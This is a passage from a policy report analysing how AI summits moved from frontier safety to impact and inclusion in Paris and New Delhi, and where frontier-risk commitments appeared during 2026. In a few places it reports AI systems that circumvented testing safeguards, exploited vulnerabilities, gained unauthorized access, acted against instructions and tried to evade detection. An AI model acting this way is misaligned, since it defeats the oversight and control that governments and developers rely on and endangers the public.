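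Acharya's theory begins with a foreign norm and a local community that receives it, but India had endorsed the frontier-safety norm when governments first wrote it down, so the norm was partly India's own. When ASEAN adapted common security, it changed what the norm meant in Southeast Asia and left the European version alone. India, however, was hosting the forum responsible for the original norm, so anything it removed there was also missing from the text that about 90 governments endorsed, including those of countries with frontier developers. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out that research on localisation has not examined how it affects a norm's stability worldwide, which is the main question in this case.

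The theory does not easily explain silence, because both kinds of dispute require someone to make an argument, and the signatories in New Delhi made none about frontier risk. But it also holds that a norm is stable while its members still call violations violations, and is eroding when violations become common and nobody objects. Ministers missed their own target date for proposing risk thresholds, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions this. Outside groups, by contrast, still publish the names of companies that owe a safety framework. The norm seems to have weakened more among the summits' governments than among the people who monitor the companies.

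### Four explanations for the change

India may have produced the New Delhi texts without being the main reason for the move from safety to impact and inclusion. Four explanations for the move are plausible, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| India's own priorities | Development subjects appear, and the words India cares about survive |
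| A drift that began in Paris | Frontier risk fades before India takes over, then fades further |
| American opposition to global AI governance | Language the American government dislikes disappears, and the United States signs |
| The need for about 90 signatures | Language that any government dislikes disappears, and the host works to add names |

More than one of these may be true. A host that wants many signatures, for example, will give the most weight to the objections of the government whose signature it most wants.

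### What had already changed in Paris

The removal of frontier risk began before India's summit, when the Paris statement dropped the word "frontier" and the plan for thresholds. CSIS observed that leaders in Paris also substantially played down safety in their speeches. President Macron described a European model of AI that protected intellectual property, creativity and children, but left out safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. Many companies had by then written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the event, which they used to show new products.

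The timing also makes American opposition a poor explanation for the change in Paris. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the leaked draft of 30 January already lacked the frontier passages. His administration could hardly have forced that change in ten days, and it rejected the resulting text anyway. France had its own reason to talk about opportunity, since it was seeking investment and announced more than €109 billion in commitments. India announced even larger pledges a year later. The "drift" may therefore have come from two successive hosts having similar incentives, which would make it a form of the host-priorities explanation.

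India also shared responsibility for Paris as co-chair, so that summit doesn't give a clean picture of what would have happened without India.

### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, apparently for opposite reasons, according to Law Gazette. The United States gave no formal explanation. Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, also describes wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason.

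The British government wanted a stronger text. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

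A year later both countries signed in New Delhi. The American signature fits what observers had said about Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" or "climate". Its passage on energy covers efficiency and growing demand, which an administration eager to build data centres could accept.

India's priorities alone do not easily explain these omissions, since inclusion and climate were both part of the summit's programme. India may have dropped the words to win signatures, especially that of the United States, the most valuable one missing from the Paris declaration. But good relations with India could have been reason enough for the United States to sign a harmless text. It was also gaining from India directly. The day before the declaration's release, the two countries signed a separate agreement to seek a global approach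 to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Khaleej Times reported.

In his speech, Kratsios argued that people adopt AI when they trust it, that frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" help earn this trust, and that standards for AI agents should be "industry-led". The declaration's passage on secure AI links the same ideas in similar words. The similarity may mean that American negotiators influenced the passage, but such phrases are common in official writing about AI, and Kratsios may have chosen language that matched a text his government had already accepted.

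The British signature is harder to explain. Britain's complaint in Paris should have led it to refuse again, because the New Delhi text does not mention governance and has only a vague phrase about security. Perhaps Britain no longer expected summit declarations to settle such questions, or wanted to avoid offending India. It may also have found signing easier once Washington had agreed. Its signature counts against the idea that governments sign only when a text meets their stated demands.

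### The renamed institutes

Both countries had meanwhile removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Sims reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

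The American change was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would still examine "demonstrable risks" from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name, though Brookings still called it a network of safety institutes in March 2026.

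These changes suggest that British and American usage influenced the choice of "secure" in the New Delhi declaration more than Indian usage did. India had kept "safe" or "safety" in the names of its own institute and the summit's working group. The British and American governments had moved from "safety" to "security" months before anyone drafted the declaration.

However, the new names explain the choice of words better than they explain why severe misuse is missing. Both institutes still worked on severe misuse and named the weapons that concerned them, so the drafters in New Delhi could have written about "security" and still mentioned pathogens and cyberattacks. The American government had not banned the word "safety" either. Brookings cites official guidance from April 2025 directing US agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". American opposition to global rules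 therefore does not show that US negotiators would have rejected every mention of safety.

### Ninety signatures and China's small delegation

Vaishnaw told reporters that India was "just trying to maximise the number" of endorsers, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). This does not show that India weakened the text to get more names, because the wording was already finished and the delay only added countries.

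A text can include the word "safe" and still win the support of many countries. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution proposed by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Paris statement also kept the word, and 58 countries signed it. If the word was dropped in New Delhi to gain signatures, it was probably because one or a few governments had changed their position since 2024, most visibly the American government. The omission of human rights is different, because several other signatories could have wanted them left out.

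China might have argued for stronger language on governance, which it supports in principle. But IAPS reports that China's delegation, led by vice minister of science and technology Chen Jiachang, was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements. Chen called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance but did not mention the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had announced the previous year. One participant found the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

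The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which may fully explain the size of China's delegation. Reports before the summit also suggested that China wanted to observe without dominating. The delegation's size is weak evidence about the wording, because negotiators finished their work before the delegates arrived. China's signature is equally weak evidence, because China had also signed the Bletchley Park text, which centred on frontier risk, and the Paris text, which barely mentioned it, before signing the Indian text, which left it out.

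### How much India caused

India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so a long-standing objection to frontier safety cannot explain the summit's move away from safety. India had the same prime minister in 2023 and 2026, whereas Britain and the United States had both changed governments. India's priorities could still have shifted, particularly once it was the host and wanted investment, but it had much less reason than the new American administration to reject the declaration.

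The company pledges are the best evidence of what India wanted for itself, because they did not need the agreement of 90 governments or the White House. India asked for usage data and language tests when it could have asked for progress on the Seoul promises. The companies had to consent, so India was not completely free, but its priorities explain the pledges better than American opposition or the search for signatures does.

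Responsibility for the declaration is more divided. India put access and development at the centre, but the organisers in Paris had already removed most of the frontier agenda. The disappearance of "safety" and "inclusion" suggests a concession to other governments, most plausibly the United States. But the public record does not show whether the United States demanded the change or Indian officials avoided words they expected it to refuse. Even an earlier draft with governments' comments might not settle this, because Indian officials could have removed the words before circulating the text.

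## Where frontier-risk commitments were made after New Delhi

Leaders' texts addressed frontier AI again within four months of the New Delhi declaration, regardless of which government had wanted the word "safety" left out of it. Governments and companies discussed the dangers of frontier AI in Évian, Washington and Paris during 2026, at meetings outside the summit series. India did not sign either of the two main government statements that autumn.

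### What counts as a place on the agenda

Leaders can mention a danger in speeches for years without anyone having to act on it. Five signs show whether governments have gone further:

- a text that names the danger
- a party with a duty to do something about it
- a deadline
- a body that checks what happened afterwards
- the participation of the states where companies build frontier models

The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul show why follow-up matters. The target date for setting them passed, and no body was responsible for checking what had happened.

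Participation matters because so few countries host the work. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Brookings' summary of a UN scientific panel's findings. Other governments can still influence companies that want to sell in their markets, but they cannot easily inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing.

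The table applies the five signs to the main forums of 2026, with the New Delhi declaration for comparison.

| Forum | Text naming the danger | Party with a duty | Deadline | Follow-up body | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | No | None | None | None | Both |
| G7 at Évian, June | Frontier models, in finance and cybersecurity | Finance officials and cyber experts, to discuss and share information | None | Existing G7 groups | US only |
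| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel, July | Yes, in the panel's report | None | None, but a second session in May 2027 | The panel, through its reports | Both |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | "Security governance", one of eight areas in an action plan | None clear | None clear | A new organisation, still being set up | China as host |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Yes | Companies and governments, by request | None | Only proposed | Neither |
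| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety of the companies' models | Six companies | 31 December 2026 and January 2027 | White House task force | US only |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Yes, including loss of control | Governments and developers that signed | None | None | Neither |

No forum has all five. The firmest dates are in Washington, and the fullest description of the danger is in Paris. Only the United Nations included both leading AI powers.

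### Évian: finance, hacking and access to models

The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They addressed frontier AI in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is mostly about trade and energy. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for banks and jobs. They also asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify good practices, "as appropriate". They set no date for either task, and the paragraph does not mention weapons or loss of control.

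This is much narrower than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it at least gives named officials something to do. The leaders cited the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models as their reason. They probably had in mind the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The discussions at the meeting went further than the text. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto notes that founders and chief executives of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time. They discussed access to frontier models and cooperation against cyberterrorism. The leaders also considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

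In New Delhi, India had focused on access to cheaper processors and shared data for development. The access question in Évian was which governments could use a model that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Any country excluded would have to defend its banks and power grid with weaker tools, so safety and inclusion were becoming harder to negotiate separately.

France had invited India to Évian as a partner, along with Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. The statement lists only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea as supporters. India's absence from the list is weak evidence of its view on AI, because most of the statement covers other subjects, including criticism of state-directed trade policies that India may not have wanted to endorse.

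### The United Nations and Shanghai in July

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states met alongside companies, researchers and civil society. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the phrase the New Delhi signatories had shortened. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption and economic growth.

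The consultations before the meeting produced the best available evidence on what governments want from such forums. More than 1,500 written submissions came in over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Indian organisers had therefore judged other governments' priorities fairly well. However, the citizens of those countries may not agree with the ranking, and a government that ranks safety second may still want it on the agenda.

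The Dialogue's scientific counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all the UN's regions. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. This poses a problem for India's domestic guidelines, which recommend assessing risk from empirical evidence of harm.

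The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise the evidence. Keeping evidence separate from policy protects the panel, but another body must then turn its findings into obligations, and it is unclear whether the Dialogue can. The panel has a three-year mandate, whereas the General Assembly has authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. In a later Brookings discussion, some participants valued the Geneva talks as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found them abstract.

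China held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, together with a high-level meeting on governance. Its published results would have fit the New Delhi summit's agenda. They were a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, much like India's Global AI Impact Commons, and an action plan covering computing, open ecosystems, security governance and five other areas. Twenty-nine countries also signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

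The American government promoted growth in its own forums. At a June summit of Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 document dated 2 September in North Carolina, opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. India's preference for adoption and development therefore had plenty of support outside the summit series.

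### The September call and the Security Council

Norway and Finland led a statement by leaders and ministers, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories said they were acting because AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". This was a change from Bletchley Park, where governments had warned of what future models might do.

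They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request revives the idea of thresholds from Seoul. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without human help. Under the proposal, crossing that threshold would trigger a meeting of states, whatever the developer decided. But the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" such a body, and they named no date.

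The request for "mandatory" testing has a similar weakness. The leaders addressed it to companies, although only a legislature or regulator can make a test mandatory, and they did not promise to pass such laws at home. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described them as urging binding safety measures, which is accurate if it is read as a call for such measures and not a commitment to enact them.

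Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed by that day. The countries included Germany, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa and Türkiye had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India, the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the statement, though it remained open to more signatures.

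The leaders had asked for tests of finished models but set no limit on how companies develop them, and campaigners wanted more. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who had complained in New Delhi about the official outcome, responded with a statement whose title began *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

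Two days after the call, company heads and researchers briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Without a common definition, one company might report every blocked attempt and another only successful break-ins, and nobody could compare their figures.

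Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This resembles the promise to stop that OpenAI and others made in Seoul. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others were complying. In AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

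These speeches were not binding, but they raised severe risk before an audience that included the governments of the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council.

### The White House Accord

The American government had opposed most of this throughout the first half of the year. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented rejecting global governance as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios said the American shift from safety to opportunity began with Vance's speech in Paris.

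US domestic policy, however, had begun to change by the summer. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a classified process to designate "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing one. Brookings points out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not explain what officials would do with the 30 days, beyond deciding whether a model qualifies.

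On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

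The summary was fair in September, when the accord had no dates. The follow-up was quicker than any in the summit series. A federal task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

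By 31 December each company has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force and that a company faces no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards.

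The promise to hire an auditor is easy to check because the companies are named and anyone can ask them on 1 January who their auditor is. The value of the audits is less certain because the companies choose and pay their own auditors, who will start before the standards for internal controls exist. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures allow great danger. The reported goals also include no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

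The accord largely fits the American position in New Delhi, because Kratsios had rejected *global* governance and this arrangement is national. It covers most of the leading American developers and gives other countries no say, although their citizens would share the harm if a model caused a disaster.

### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 participants, including heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online on 9 November. He said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

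The resulting declaration, published on the Élysée's website as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), contained the strongest language on severe risk that governments and companies had signed together since Seoul. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that outsiders could compare models.

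Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore applies before release, when outsiders see least and a company might be testing its most capable system. The limit to operations "within their control" matters for signatories such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face, because a developer cannot switch off an open model that others have already downloaded.

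Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clear liability when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The New Delhi signatories had not offered people harmed by AI any route to compensation.

Several of the promises are weaker than they look. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements, so a company could change nothing and still comply. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this binds them only where such standards exist. The American task force's standards are due in January. If they count, the companies that signed in Paris may have committed themselves to following US rules.

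The French safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as weak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism is sound on enforcement, since the call has no deadline and no body to review progress. But the text is still far more specific than anything governments endorsed in New Delhi.

The lists of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Nicolas Miailhe for AI Safety Connect. By 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese firm Sakana AI was no longer listed. The wording also differs slightly, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in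 the French and Dutch versions but not in the Canadian one.

Neither list includes India, the United States or China. Of the seven companies that made promises in both Seoul and New Delhi, Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Washington accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft and Cohere signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither. A government checking what a particular developer had promised would now have to consult four documents.

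### What India's absence means

Indian officials spoke about safety during these months. In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that India wanted AI to be safe as well as inclusive. India also negotiated with Washington for access to Claude Mythos. But India had signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, according to the signatory lists published on 21 September and 10 November.

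Concern for developing countries does not explain this well. Kenya and South Africa signed the first, and Sierra Leone signed the second. The September signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and asked for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Both requests would have fit India's position in New Delhi.

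India may have had other reasons for not signing, such as protecting its talks with the United States or avoiding a compulsory testing rule that its own guidelines did not recommend. It may also have objected to a text that others drafted, or not have decided in time. The governments that did sign showed that one text can cover both access and frontier safety.

### The deadline for red lines

In September 2025, scientists, former officials and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Red lines are prohibitions that apply whatever the benefit, such as a ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. The campaign asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

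New Delhi was the only AI summit between the call and its deadline, and it produced no response to the call. Neither the declaration nor the companies' commitments contain a prohibition or a threshold, and the working group on safety produced only tools and guidance. The next summit is about six months after the deadline.

There were partial answers outside the summit series. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be a red line if states adopted it, and the September leaders' institution could help verify one. The Paris signatories came close by promising to build shutdown mechanisms, but they did not set a rule for when to use them. None of the main texts of 2026 up to early December contains a prohibition that both the United States and China have accepted.

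On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends at the end of the year, so his successor will have to pursue it. By September, at least one candidate to succeed him had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

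On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so a compact could cover all three, but it would need the agreement of governments that had just endorsed a document about prosperity.

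### What Switzerland has planned for Geneva

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, set the summit's direction in August 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and to create the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly.

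The first priority is almost the same as India's "impact". The second leaves more room for frontier risk than the New Delhi declaration did, because it covers how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. It could include a session on testing models during training or one on accurate medical chatbots. Neither priority mentions severe risk, thresholds or loss of control, and the word "trust" in the motto is closer to New Delhi's vocabulary than to Bletchley's.

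The Federal Council chose these aims before the September call, the American accord and the Paris Call, so it could sharpen the second priority without abandoning its plan. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to carry out the aims. She will help shape the summit's themes, recruit senior participants and encourage any initiatives that result. The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry is leading the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries.

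The government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit. Sponsors may contribute but are to have no influence on the strategy, official agenda or political results. This rule is sensible, given that some policymakers compared the New Delhi summit to a trade fair, but it cannot stop a host from softening a text to please company executives it wants to attend.

Little of New Delhi's work carries over automatically to the Geneva summit. The clearest item is the companies' promise to publish usage statistics by then. Partnership on AI intends to track that and earlier pledges, but no official body has the task. The Geneva hosts could also ask about newer promises, since by June the six American companies should have had outside auditors for almost six months, and the second UN Dialogue will have met a month before. The hosts could present those results to governments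 that had no part in the accord, though nothing in the August aims commits them to do so.

### Whether New Delhi pushed frontier risk off the agenda

Leaders and companies produced at least three substantial statements on frontier AI between September and November, which suggests that the Indian summit did not drive frontier risk off the international agenda. By the five signs, the subject had a firmer place on that agenda at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

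It is also hard to blame India for losing a frontier agenda that was already gone after the Paris summit, though India did not restore it. RUSI wrote that discussions of risk in Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations presented companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

The narrower criticism, that New Delhi kept frontier risk off the *summits'* agenda, is correct, and the omission has a downside. The United States, China and India all signed a warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, but no later text warning of loss of control has all three signatures. The New Delhi summit included all three governments and had about 90 signatories, and no other forum in 2026 combined that reach with a negotiated declaration.

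### Smaller forums and a divided agenda

The most precise promises on frontier risk after New Delhi came from small meetings in Washington, with one government and six companies, and in Paris, with around 50 participants. The UN Dialogue, with 193 member states, imposed no obligations.

But frontier risk also reached larger and more formal bodies, including the Dialogue and the Security Council. The G7 meets every year, and the General Assembly had created the Dialogue by resolution before the New Delhi summit, so these forums would have existed whatever India put in its declaration. The word "moved" may wrongly suggest that the summit's choice caused them to take up frontier risk.

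The result only partly resembles the two-track plan that Velasco and colleagues had proposed, with a core group that included the United States, China and India and wider discussions alongside it. In 2026 the American government worked with its own companies, France with a group of willing governments, and China with the members of a new organisation. These groups are small, but the plan's core group was meant to be small so that the main AI powers could talk to one another more easily, and those powers still met mostly apart.

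### Incidents, politics and the influence of the summits

Events explain the timing of the autumn statements better than diplomacy does. The September leaders cited recent AI incidents as the reason for their call. Bengio gave the Security Council similar examples, and the G7 leaders cited the rapid advance of frontier models. The accord, the September call and the Paris Call appeared within seven weeks of one another, more than six months after New Delhi and more than seven months before Geneva.

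France changed its position on frontier risk under the same president. In February 2025, Macron hosted a summit in Paris that barely mentioned the subject. In November 2026, also in Paris, he asked governments and companies to prepare for loss of control. Incidents may not account for the whole change, because the earlier summit was also a chance to attract investment and the November meeting was not. The United States also shifted without a change of president. The administration mocked "risk-focused obsessions" in February and was setting audit deadlines in December.

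The summits had more influence on what governments asked for once they decided to act. The Paris signatories said they were building on the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' safety commitments from Seoul, the Évian meeting, the Security Council session and the September call. They also gave a role to the international network of institutes that leaders in Seoul had supported creating. The Seoul Ministerial Statement contained an earlier version of the thresholds in the September call.

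The Paris signatories' list of precedents does not include New Delhi, although France and Britain had endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier. Such lists are partly a diplomatic courtesy, so the omission may not mean much. But negotiators who needed language on severe risk in November 2026 could find some in a company pledge from 2024 and none in the New Delhi declaration.
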